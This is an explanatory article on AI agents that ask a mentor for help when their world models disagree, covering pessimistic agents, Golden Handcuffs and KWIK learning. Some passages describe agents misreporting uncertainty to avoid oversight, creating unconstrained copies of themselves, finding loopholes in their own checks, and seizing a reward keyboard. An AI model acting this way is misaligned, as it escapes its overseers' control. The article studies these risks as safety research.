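# Whether AI agents that ask for help when their world models disagree stay cautious as they improve themselves

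## What are these agents, and what would it mean for them to stay conservative?

An AI agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, and its experience usually supports more than one prediction. In several proposed designs for safe agents, the agent therefore keeps many models of how the world works, all consistent with what it has seen. It acts on its own only when an action looks acceptable under every model it still considers plausible. Otherwise it defers, either by handing the decision to a trusted mentor or by declining to act.

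Three families of design follow this pattern. Pessimistic agents judge each plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. Learners in the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". Bayesian guardrails check the actions that another agent proposes and block those whose estimated chance of harm is too high. Most of the work on all three is mathematics about idealized agents or simple learning problems, and some of the guarantees are strong. But each guarantee applies to one agent with one rule, while AI systems learn, their developers train them further, and some may come to modify themselves or build other systems. Even if the caution works at first, it may not survive those changes.

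### Where the idea came from

The problem entered AI safety under the name "inductive ambiguity identification". In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed it first among eight proposed research topics. They asked how to train a system to notice, and tell its users, when the training data leave the right answer badly under-determined.

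Their illustration is an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well. The researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask for help.

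Taylor and colleagues took the name from an earlier agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which lists "ambiguity identification" as an open problem in teaching machines what people value. The worry is that a system trained on examples of happy people, labelled "good", could conclude that its operators want many simple animatronics that mimic happiness. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk on the 2016 agenda, outlines six problems with highly capable systems and gives technical detail on only this one.

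Taylor and colleagues also wrote in the 2016 agenda that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. An agent that asks for help only because it has not yet found a way to avoid asking would fail that standard.

A more recent case shows why better training alone may not remove the need to ask. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that only ever held mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on it. The robot's training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Its designers could add vases to the training data, but they could not add everything, and new kinds of situations will keep arising after training ends. Plaut also does not think that people can watch every action of every deployed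 system, since there will be too many systems and human reactions may be too slow. He proposes that the agent recognize its own uncertainty, request supervision, and act cautiously until help arrives.

### World models, weights and mentors

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the fullest formal version of such an agent, and most of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from that agent's design.

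A world model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. Because these probabilities can depend on the whole history, a model can describe a world that runs normally until some event and then goes permanently wrong. The agent starts by giving each model a prior weight, a positive number for how likely it thinks the model is to be true. These weights add up to 1. After each step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights.

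This is ordinary Bayesian updating, so two models that have made identical predictions so far keep the ratio of weights they began with. If they differ only about what follows a broken vase, that ratio won't change until the agent observes what happens after a vase breaks.

The plausible set contains the models that the agent still considers. Cohen and Hutter's agent builds this set by adding models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, called the pessimism level. For a 95% pessimistic agent, β is 0.95.

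Then it applies the maxmin rule. For each policy (a full plan for what to do after any history) the agent works out the expected value under every model in the set, where value means the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It notes the lowest of these values and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

chosen policy = argmax over policies π of [ min over models ν in the plausible set of V(π, ν) ]

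The weights determine which models are in the set, but they don't otherwise affect the choice of plan. A model with a weight of 0.06 can rule out a plan just as a model with a weight of 0.6 can.

Decision theorists knew about this kind of rule well before anyone applied it to AI safety. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) discusses it under the name Γ-maximin, alongside several rival rules. Γ-maximin departs from the standard advice to maximize expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and counts imprecise probabilities, where a single probability function is inadequate, among four major challenges to it.

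Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give an intuitive reason for looking at the worst model in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a paper on guardrails. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote goes wrong whenever that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues correct for how well each one is supported.

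The mentor is a human, or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose an action when the agent asks. This role is less demanding than a supervisor's. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. If the agent learns from the mentor's own actions, the mentor has to act safely but doesn't have to spot every danger in advance.

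All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption nearly harmless by including roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, but nobody could run the resulting agent. For a system that someone could build, the assumption is strong. Taylor and colleagues raised the same concern about KWIK learning, because without realizability the right hypothesis might never be in the plausible set. Suppose the coffee robot had no model in which breaking a vase is bad. Its models would then agree, so it would break the vase with full confidence and without asking. Disagreement between models cannot reveal a shared blind spot, which is a dangerous case that every plausible model wrongly rates as safe.

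### The coffee robot in numbers

Plaut's robot might have three world models, with weights invented for this example. In the model with weight 0.6, the vase is irrelevant. In the model with weight 0.3, the owner would like it gone. In the model with weight 0.1, breaking it is a disaster, after which all reward is zero. The robot can reach slowly around the vase, a routine movement worth 0.7 under every model, or sweep the vase aside, which it has never done.

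| Action | Irrelevant (0.6) | Owner wants it gone (0.3) | Disaster (0.1) | Expected value | Worst case, all models | Worst case without the disaster model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach around (routine) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sweep aside (novel) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximizes expected value sweeps the vase aside, because 0.9 is greater than 0.7. It would hold back only if the disaster model had a weight above 0.3.

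A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 must include the disaster model in its set, because the two harmless models cover only 0.9 of the weight. The worst case for sweeping is then 0, and the robot reaches around. With β = 0.85, the two harmless models are enough, so the agent leaves out the disaster model. The worst case for sweeping becomes 1, and the robot breaks the vase. Pessimism therefore drops abruptly as β falls. In this choice, an 85% pessimistic agent is no more careful than one that ignores worst cases. A small shift in the weights can have the same effect as a change in β.

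Now suppose the vase blocks the way and sweeping is the only option. The agent with β = 0.95 has no action whose worst case is above zero, so it asks the mentor, while the agent with β = 0.85 sweeps.

Cohen and Hutter's full rule makes the agent ask more often than this. At each step, the agent also draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. If the margin is drawn evenly between 0 and 2, which is one of their suggestions, and the computed value is 1, the careful robot would ask about 15% of the time even when it could reach around the vase. The agent learns what the mentor knows through these extra questions.

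If the weights are right, the robot's caution loses it 0.2 in expected value each time it reaches around. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, acknowledge a more general version of this drawback in their own design, which cannot distinguish good novelty from bad and so puts some harmless actions out of the agent's reach. Theirs is the newest design in the pessimistic family, but it does not use the maxmin rule. The agent maximizes ordinary expected value, but its beliefs allow for a huge loss that never occurs in the true environment, and it yields to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold.

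### Improvement, and the end of asking

"Self-improvement" can mean several things, and they put different strains on a rule for asking.

One way an agent can improve itself is by learning from more data. Its world models and its rule for asking stay the same while the weights on the models change, and it should ask for help less as it learns. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of asking for help goes to zero, and they present this as a virtue, since an agent that always needed its mentor would save nobody any work.

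Harder optimization, through more search or more training towards a score, makes a system better at finding whatever scores well, including actions that score well by mistake. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a video-game player that finds a glitch worth many points and stops playing the game as its programmers intended. Smarter systems are better at finding such loopholes in their training and tests. A rule for when to ask for help is also a kind of test, and a strong enough search may find a rare action that passes when it should not. Bengio and colleagues describe a related danger for guardrails, in which an agent steers towards unusual states where harm has occurred but the record shows none.

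Finally, an agent may rewrite itself or help create a new agent. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains why it is hard to make either kind of successor safely. The original agent cannot check what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because if it could work that out in advance, the successor would not be smarter. The original agent has to rely instead on a more abstract argument about how the successor reasons.

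Real development can mix these changes together. Another round of training may both give a system new data and optimize it harder, and the system may have written some of the training code. The distinction still matters because a proof that covers learning may not cover the other changes.

How often an agent asks for help is therefore a poor measure of whether it has stayed conservative. Designers want the agent to ask less as it learns what it needed to know, but a decline for any other reason is a warning. Three different histories can lead an agent to stop asking.

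In the good case, the robot has settled the question correctly. The mentor lifts the vase onto a shelf and makes the coffee, and the robot receives the usual reward. After enough such experience, the robot has a routine for blocked counters that all its plausible models predict will earn a good reward. It can then stop asking for help, even though it still doesn't know how breaking a vase would affect its reward.

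The agent can also settle the question wrongly. Say the disaster model is true, and the robot watches its mentor shove a cheap plastic pot out of the way. Suppose this sight is four times as likely under the harmless models as under the disaster model. By Bayes' rule the weight of the disaster model drops from 0.1 to about 0.027. The harmless models now cover 0.973, more than the 0.95 that the careful robot requires, so the true model leaves the set and the questions end. The robot followed its rule exactly, and one misleading observation was enough. (A prior with more weight on the disaster model, or a higher β, would have needed stronger evidence to go wrong.)

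Something can also bypass or remove the rule while the question is still open. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, so he wants developers to train the agent to ask, with the agent unsure of its own true objective. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that an agent built to their design might create a copy of itself without its constraints. The original would still yield to its mentor whenever its predicted value fell too low, but by then the mentor might be unable to stop the copy.

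An agent fails to stay conservative only if it gives a wrong answer or loses its rule of asking for help when its models disagree. An agent that asks a thousand questions in its first year and none in its tenth may still be just as cautious, provided it would ask again if its models disagreed.

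## How does a pessimistic agent avoid doing what has never been done before?

Like the careful coffee robot, Cohen and Hutter's agent follows the plan with the best worst case over its plausible set of world models, unless it hands the decision to its mentor. The agent also keeps mentor-models, which are guesses at the mentor's policy. It updates them only on steps where it asked for help, because those are the only steps where it sees the mentor choose. The mentor chooses the action if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, where Y is the plan's worst-case value, X is the value of following a randomly drawn mentor-model in a randomly drawn world model, and Z is the random positive margin.

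The case Y = 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the "zero condition", matters most for safety. It made the careful robot turn to its mentor when the vase blocked the way. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the operators always give at least some small positive reward. The agent doesn't know this, so it still counts a future of zero reward as possible, though it never sees one. In the February 2020 AI Alignment Forum post that introduced the work, Cohen notes that if the operators did give zero reward at some point, the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

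Hutter had earlier designed an optimistic agent with Peter Sunehag, which assumed the best outcome its models allowed so that it would explore. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst and sticks to what it knows, so the mentor has to do the exploring.

### What the agent gains from its mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to 0, and that in the limit the agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models.

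The argument starts from a fact about Bayesian learning. As evidence builds up, each world model either comes to agree with the truth about where the agent's own behaviour leads, or loses all its weight. The models in the plausible set therefore end up predicting the agent's own future correctly. Suppose the mentor's way of acting still stayed better than the agent's by some fixed amount. Then X would keep beating Y + Z with a probability that never dwindled, so the agent would keep asking. By asking, it would see where the mentor's choices lead. Its plausible models would become accurate about those choices too, and the maxmin rule would then adopt them, which contradicts the supposition. (The full proof looks one more step ahead at a time and pushes the mentor's advantage further and further into the future, until discounting makes it worthless.)

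These results come with no time bounds. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except for bounds on how well an agent predicts its own path. They add that nobody can bound an agent's total losses there, because the environment may contain traps, mistakes that no later action can undo.

The agent's probability of asking for help goes to 0, but this does not imply that it eventually stops asking. If it asked with probability 1/t at step t, for example, it would go on asking forever, more and more rarely. The only questions that Cohen and Hutter prove to be finite in number are those prompted by the zero condition.

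### Why it respects precedent

The paper's main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Formally, an event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and E happens when the agent's actual history becomes one of them. "The robot has just swept a vase off the counter" is an event in this sense. Write μ for the true world and w(μ) for the prior weight that the agent gives it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the one to make E happen for the first time, except with a probability of at most

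(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event E. The mentor may still cause E, and the theorem does not limit this.

The proof relies on an imaginary world, μ_E, that is identical to the true world, μ, until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. For the coffee robot, μ_E could be a world just like ours except that all reward stops once the robot has swept a vase to the floor. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the agent considers μ_E by giving the agent every world model that a program can run within chosen limits on time and memory. They also restrict the theorem to events that a program can recognize within matching limits. Adding a check for E to the program for μ therefore produces a program for μ_E that stays within the limits.

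Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so their weights keep the ratio that the prior gave them, which is c_E.

Suppose μ_E is in the plausible set and the agent considers a plan that begins by causing E. The plan earns nothing under μ_E, so its worst-case value is 0. If another plan has a worst-case value above 0, the agent prefers that plan. Otherwise, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses. In both cases, the agent does not cause E.

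The agent can therefore fail only if μ_E drops out of the plausible set. The models outside that set hold less than 1 − β of the total weight, so μ_E stays in the set as long as its own weight is above 1 − β. Misleading evidence could push μ_E out by lowering the true world's weight, and μ_E's weight with it, but this is unlikely. The inverse of the true world's weight behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a 1 in k chance of ever multiplying the stake by k. The true world's weight therefore has at most a 1 in k chance of ever falling to 1/k of its starting value.

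Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true world starts with a weight of 0.01, c_E is 2^−10 (about a thousandth), and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure. With k = 20, there is at least a 95% chance that the true world's weight never falls to 0.0005. The weight of μ_E then stays above 0.0005/1,024, or about 5 × 10^−7. So 1 − β must be about 5 × 10^−7, which makes β roughly 0.9999995. The careful coffee robot, at β = 0.95, could leave out a hundred thousand times as much weight.

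The designers need only an upper limit on how hard E is to compute and a high enough β, so they don't have to define E. Cohen has in mind the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The theorem applies to this event if recognizing it takes no more computation than the limit allows.

E can also be "an action that the mentor would never take". The agent is unlikely to cause E before the mentor does, so with β close enough to 1, E probably never happens. Cohen and Hutter also conclude that causing E cannot be a useful means to the agent's other ends, because while μ_E is in the plausible set, a plan's worst-case value is zero from the moment it causes E.

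The theorem may not prevent harm when an action's effects are delayed. Suppose E is "the camera has shown a broken vase", and the robot nudges a vase, which topples and smashes a moment later. By the time E counts as happening, every action available to the robot completes it, so the zero condition passes the move to the mentor. Formally, the robot has respected precedent, though its nudge broke the vase. To cover the nudge itself, E has to be something like "an action that will probably lead to a broken vase". Cohen points out that the theorem applies to this event too, but it may fall outside the limits that sufficed for the simpler event, because predicting a disaster can take far more computation than recognizing one. If it does, the agent may have no μ_E for it, and the theorem offers no protection.

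### What high pessimism costs

A plausible set that leaves out only a two-millionth of the weight contains μ_E for E, the event that worried the designers. It also contains similar worlds for many events nobody was concerned about, such as the first use of a new brand of coffee or the first time the robot hums. If such an event is about as simple as E, its version of μ_E has about as much weight and stays in the set for as long, so the agent will be just as unwilling to cause it.

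Designers can lower the required β a little. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long initial period and using the posterior from that period as the agent's new prior, so that the true world starts with a large weight. But c_E doesn't change, because ordinary experience can't distinguish μ from μ_E. Even if the true world started with almost all the weight, the same 5% tolerance would require 1 − β to be about 5 × 10^−5. More complicated events have a smaller c_E, and each halving of c_E halves the permitted 1 − β.

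Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would still be useful. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to act on any pattern that is 99% likely to be real given the evidence, and they think people very often miss such patterns. Such an agent could therefore outperform a human mentor, which is its advantage over a system that only imitates one. But in the worked example, the theorem requires β = 0.9999995. Few patterns are that certain, so an agent with that β would have much less room to improve on its mentor.

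Cohen says in his post that he is not sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe. Such an agent would need more observations before it acted by itself, and it might never become much better than a human.

He does have one reason to hope that a lower β would be enough in practice. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about its reward. Either the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward maximizer that gives enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis will try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set also has to consider that seizing the keyboard is worth very little if the satisfaction hypothesis is true. That hypothesis has a sizeable weight, so even a moderate β would include it. The paper cautiously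 presents this argument as motivation for pessimism, not as proof that it works.

In a comment under the post, Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, said he thought people underrated a basic point, that AI systems can in some sense avoid existential risk just by not doing wild, high-impact things in new situations. He saw risk aversion as one way to achieve that. He also thought pessimism was open to criticisms similar to those of impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world too much. It is unclear whether any method that uses no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

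Shah says that he did not try to follow all the mathematics, and two of his statements don't quite match it. He writes that the agent asks the mentor finitely many times, which is more than Cohen and Hutter prove. He also attributes to Cohen the view that a safe enough agent may end up always deferring, but with any β below 1, the probability of deferring eventually goes to 0. His broader criticism still stands, because the paper gives no limit on how long that takes, and an agent that defers for longer than anyone will run it is no more useful than one that defers forever.

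### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen make the agent cautious more simply, with an imagined loss instead of the maxmin rule. The true rewards again lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar behaviour to keep earning them. Anything new could improve on that only slightly, and it might bring a reward of −L.

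For the coffee robot, suppose L is 1,000 and the disaster model predicts −1,000 forever after a broken vase. Sweeping the vase aside has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99.1, so the robot reaches around it instead, which has an expected value of 0.7. If the vase blocks the way, the best expected value is −99.1. The agent yields to a mentor whenever its best expected value is −1 or lower, so the mentor takes over for one step, and then the agent checks again.

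A small probability of disaster is enough to set off this trigger. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most (1 − p) − p·L, which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). For L = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.2%. In the earlier plastic pot story, one misleading observation cut the weight of the disaster model to 2.7%, and the 95% pessimistic robot stopped asking for help. The Golden Handcuffs robot would still ask, because 2.7% is far above its threshold.

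The agent would learn little about what its mentors can do if it asked for help only when in trouble, so it also hands control to mentors for longer periods that start at random. Ebtekar and Cohen call these periods rollouts. A rollout begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor, the number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, mentors are in control more than half the time around step 1,000, about a fifth of the time around step one million, and about 3% of the time around step one billion.

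This schedule lets Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate, which the 2020 paper could not do. The agent's regret is how far its prospects fall short of those it would have under its best mentor. For any small ε, the expected number of the first T steps with regret of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). For scale, T^(2/3) is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion.

However, that rate has large constants. The full bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls contains the term 4(L + 2)²·ln(1/w_μ)·T^(2/3), where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment. No squared shortfall can exceed 1, so a bound larger than T rules nothing out. With L = 1,000, w_μ = 2^−20 and a single mentor, the bound is larger than T until T reaches about 2 × 10^23. A real agent might do far better than its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee this within any realistic lifetime.

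The bound on safety triggers is more encouraging. As long as the true rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which the agent yields because its value is too low is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ).

With γ = 0.9 and the same L and w_μ, this is 10,000 × 13.86, or about 139,000 steps in total, however long the agent runs. At one step per second, that is about a day and a half.

### The n-th time something happens

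For safety, Ebtekar and Cohen give the agent a prior over all environments that a program can generate, in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether the event E has just occurred. Every environment in the prior has a twin that behaves the same until E occurs and then gives a reward of −L forever. Describing the twin takes about K(E) + C extra bits, where C is a fixed constant, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^(K(E)+C). This is the μ_E construction again, with −L in place of 0. Because the agent averages over its models, a twin with a tiny weight still affects its choices if L is large enough.

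If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor does. This guarantee has no failure probability. It also doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment, because every environment has a twin and the ratio between them holds whichever one is true. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore describe the 2020 safety bound as looser than theirs.

They also cover repetitions, in a result that they number Corollary 6. If the agent's own policy causes E for the n-th time, then

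n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E)−C),

with the logarithm in base 2. Suppose K(E) + C is 10 bits and L is 2^20, about a million. The right-hand side is then 1,024, and the smallest n that satisfies the inequality is 38. Mentors must have brought about the first 37 occurrences before the agent's own policy can bring about another. A single broken vase, perhaps a mentor's accident, does not give the agent a licence to break more. In the 2020 design, μ_E predicts zero reward after E, so the first ordinary reward after a mentor causes E refutes it. Protection against a second occurrence would have to come from a separate imaginary world, with a smaller constant of its own.

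The agent treats a moment as novel if a short program, reading the history as it unfolds, would halt exactly then. "Halt when glass first breaks" is one such program. No short program singles out the making of an ordinary cup of coffee, so the agent makes it without asking for help. But "halt at step one million" is also short, so an agent with a large L will ask for help at step one million even if nothing unusual is happening.

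Stronger protection again requires more deference. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the guarantee requires, and doubling L doubles the bound on safety triggers. An L of 1,000 covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 10 bits. If the total were 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, L would have to be around 10^30, and the bound on triggers would be around 10^32 steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the constant C exists but give no value for it, so designers could not use the theorem to choose L for a real system.

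| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent values a plan | Worst case over the heaviest models | Average over all models, with −L as a possible reward |
| What designers adjust | β | L |
| When the agent asks | A sampled mentor beats the worst case by a random margin, or the worst case is 0 | Expected value is −1 or lower, or a random rollout begins |
| Chance of causing E first | At most (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)) | None, if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C) |
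| Events covered | Those that a program can recognize within set limits on time and memory | Any that a program can recognize |
| Performance | Matches one mentor in the limit | Nearly matches the best of several mentors on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps |

### Limits that both designs share

Nobody can run either agent in full. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for their agent, but it evaluates every possible future up to a planning horizon. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even in a toy world with two actions, two observations and three reward levels, there are about 10^47 such futures, and the agent must score each one under many models. The Golden Handcuffs agent is even less practical, because no algorithm can compute its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen note that restricting the models, as in the 2020 paper, would produce an algorithm, but still a very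 slow one.

Practical versions of the agent would have to use approximations. Cohen imagines replacing the worst case with an adversary, a second system that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks already approximate their kind of prior well enough to build on. Neither idea comes with a proof, and Cohen warns that the safety results might not hold under approximation.

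Both agents avoid good novelty as well as bad. Ebtekar and Cohen give the example of an outcome that takes superhuman skill. If no mentor can achieve it and it can be described simply enough, the theorem showing that the agent won't cause disasters also shows that it won't reach that outcome. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided somebody can formally verify that those mentors are safe. One reader of Cohen's post commented that this kind of conservative agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If a situation calls for something nobody has done before, the mentor has to do it.

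This approach relies heavily on the mentor, and an example in the 2020 paper suggests that it does so even more than it appears to. The only actions are heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent, whatever its β, ends up choosing heads more than half the time. This improves performance, since heads has the higher reward. But suppose an outside observer is trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one, and let E be the moment the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it happens with probability 1 when the agent is involved.

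If β is close to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't take the action that completes E, so the two theorems together imply that the mentor almost certainly does. The agent's choices bring the observer close to certainty, and then one of the mentor's ordinary coin tosses completes E. A suspicious-looking run of heads is harmless, but the same could happen with an event that matters. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee depends on mentors never causing a bad event, even when they take over after other policies have acted, and they leave open how feasible that is. Designers would need mentors that act safely even in situations those mentors would never have got into themselves.

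## How does a learner that can say "I don't know" decide when to ask?

The pessimistic agents plan over whole futures, and nobody can run them in full. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning, which deals with a much smaller task, predicting one output at a time, where we can count the learner's questions exactly.

The learner starts with a class H of hypotheses, each assigning an output to every possible input. One of them, the target, is true. At each step the environment presents an input, and the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be within ε of the true output. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed bound, however long the run lasts, because otherwise a learner could meet the accuracy requirement by never predicting.

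The learner sees the true output only after it answers "I don't know", so each such answer is also a request for help. The target and the inputs can be chosen adversarially. This suits a learner that acts in the world, because its actions change which inputs it sees next.

Li and colleagues designed KWIK for efficient exploration, not safety. In their opening example, an agent travels repeatedly between two points by one of three routes, whose true costs are 12, 13 and 14. It first tries the route that costs 13. If it then fits a simple cost formula to what it has seen, it estimates 14 for both of the others and never leaves the route it knows. A KWIK learner recognizes that it can work out the cost of one other route from its data, but not the cost of the third. It provisionally assumes that the unknown stretch has zero cost, tries it, and finds the route that costs 12. In that setting,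 the agent responds to "I don't know" by exploring, but if a wrong step could be a disaster, it has to ask a mentor instead.

### What unanimity costs

The simplest general KWIK method is the enumeration algorithm, which works when H is finite and the outputs contain no noise. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that have fitted every output so far. For each new input, it compares their predictions. If they all agree, it makes that prediction. Otherwise, it answers "I don't know", sees the true output, and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong. It never removes the target, so a unanimous prediction is always correct. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 times.

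Sometimes the learner needs to ask about only a small share of the possible cases. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups of guests but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner can learn to predict every fight after saying "I don't know" at most 89 times.

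Other classes can require far more questions. Suppose a control panel has 1,000 switches and exactly one causes an explosion, which gives 1,000 hypotheses. Until the learner has found the dangerous switch, it can't be sure about any switch it hasn't asked about, so it may have to ask 999 times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses a class of this kind to show how much harder an easy problem becomes under KWIK rules.

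Learning is easy for a learner that is allowed to make mistakes. A majority-vote learner predicts whatever most of the surviving hypotheses predict, then sees the true output. Each error eliminates at least half of the survivors, so with 1,000 hypotheses it makes at most nine errors. But it never asks for help and gives no warning before an error. On the control panel, it predicts "safe" for every switch until one explodes, so it makes only one error.

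Sayedi and colleagues looked for a compromise, in which the learner may make up to k mistakes. For k = 1, the learner counts the hypotheses on the losing side of each vote. If there are fewer than √|H| of them, it goes with the majority. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", which removes at least √|H| hypotheses whichever side is right. If it does make its one mistake, fewer than √|H| hypotheses survive, and it switches to the enumeration algorithm. Either way, it asks at most about 2√|H| times. The general bound is (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)). For 1,000 hypotheses, it gives the figures below for one, two and three mistakes. The figure for no mistakes is the enumeration algorithm's limit, and the figure for nine comes from the majority-vote learner, which never asks:

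| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

(Adjusting the threshold as the list shrinks brings 63 down to about 45.)

Allowing one mistake spares the learner more than 900 questions, which is worthwhile if the mistake is an ordinary one. On the control panel, though, only one hypothesis predicts that a given switch is dangerous. The learner always overrules that hypothesis without asking, so its one mistake causes the explosion. A pessimistic agent takes a similar risk when its β is low enough to exclude a true model that has little weight.

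*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the choice in terms of penalties for mistakes and abstentions. If the learner sees the true label every round, KWIK is the special case where the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for an abstention. An infinite penalty is roughly right for an error that nobody can repair, and it means that no number of avoided questions justifies a mistake.

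Noise makes a learner that requires unanimity say "I don't know" even more often. If the true output is the probability that a coin lands heads, one toss reveals very little. By Li and colleagues' formula, estimating that probability to within 0.1, with a 5% chance of failure, takes about 185 "I don't know" answers for a single input.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on H containing the target. The definition from Li and colleagues requires the limit on "I don't know" answers to hold even when H doesn't contain the target, but allows the predictions to be wrong in that case.

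The enumeration learner can discover that H is wrong only by eliminating every hypothesis on its list. This can't happen with yes-or-no outputs. The learner asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so whichever answer is true, at least one of them predicted it. Eventually the remaining hypotheses agree on every input that comes up, and the learner stops asking. It then sees no more true outputs, so it never gets the evidence that would expose its error.

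Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) took it up in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, where the hypotheses only have to approximate the truth. They found that an efficient learner of this kind still produces an efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning, which means learning to act from rewards. But learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. The learner also wouldn't say "I don't know" where all its hypotheses make the same mistake.

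### Imitating a mentor whose choices vary

A human mentor does not always do the same thing in the same situation. A mentor who usually lifts the vase out of the way but sometimes reaches around it will eventually contradict any hypothesis that predicts a single action, so the learner can't reject a hypothesis after one wrong prediction.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use Bayesian weights on an imitator's models to decide when it should ask for help. The imitator tries to act as a human demonstrator would, rather than to pursue reward. Each of its models gives the probability that the demonstrator takes each action after any history. It updates the models' weights only on steps where the demonstrator acts.

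To choose an action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The probability that the imitator takes a given action is the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

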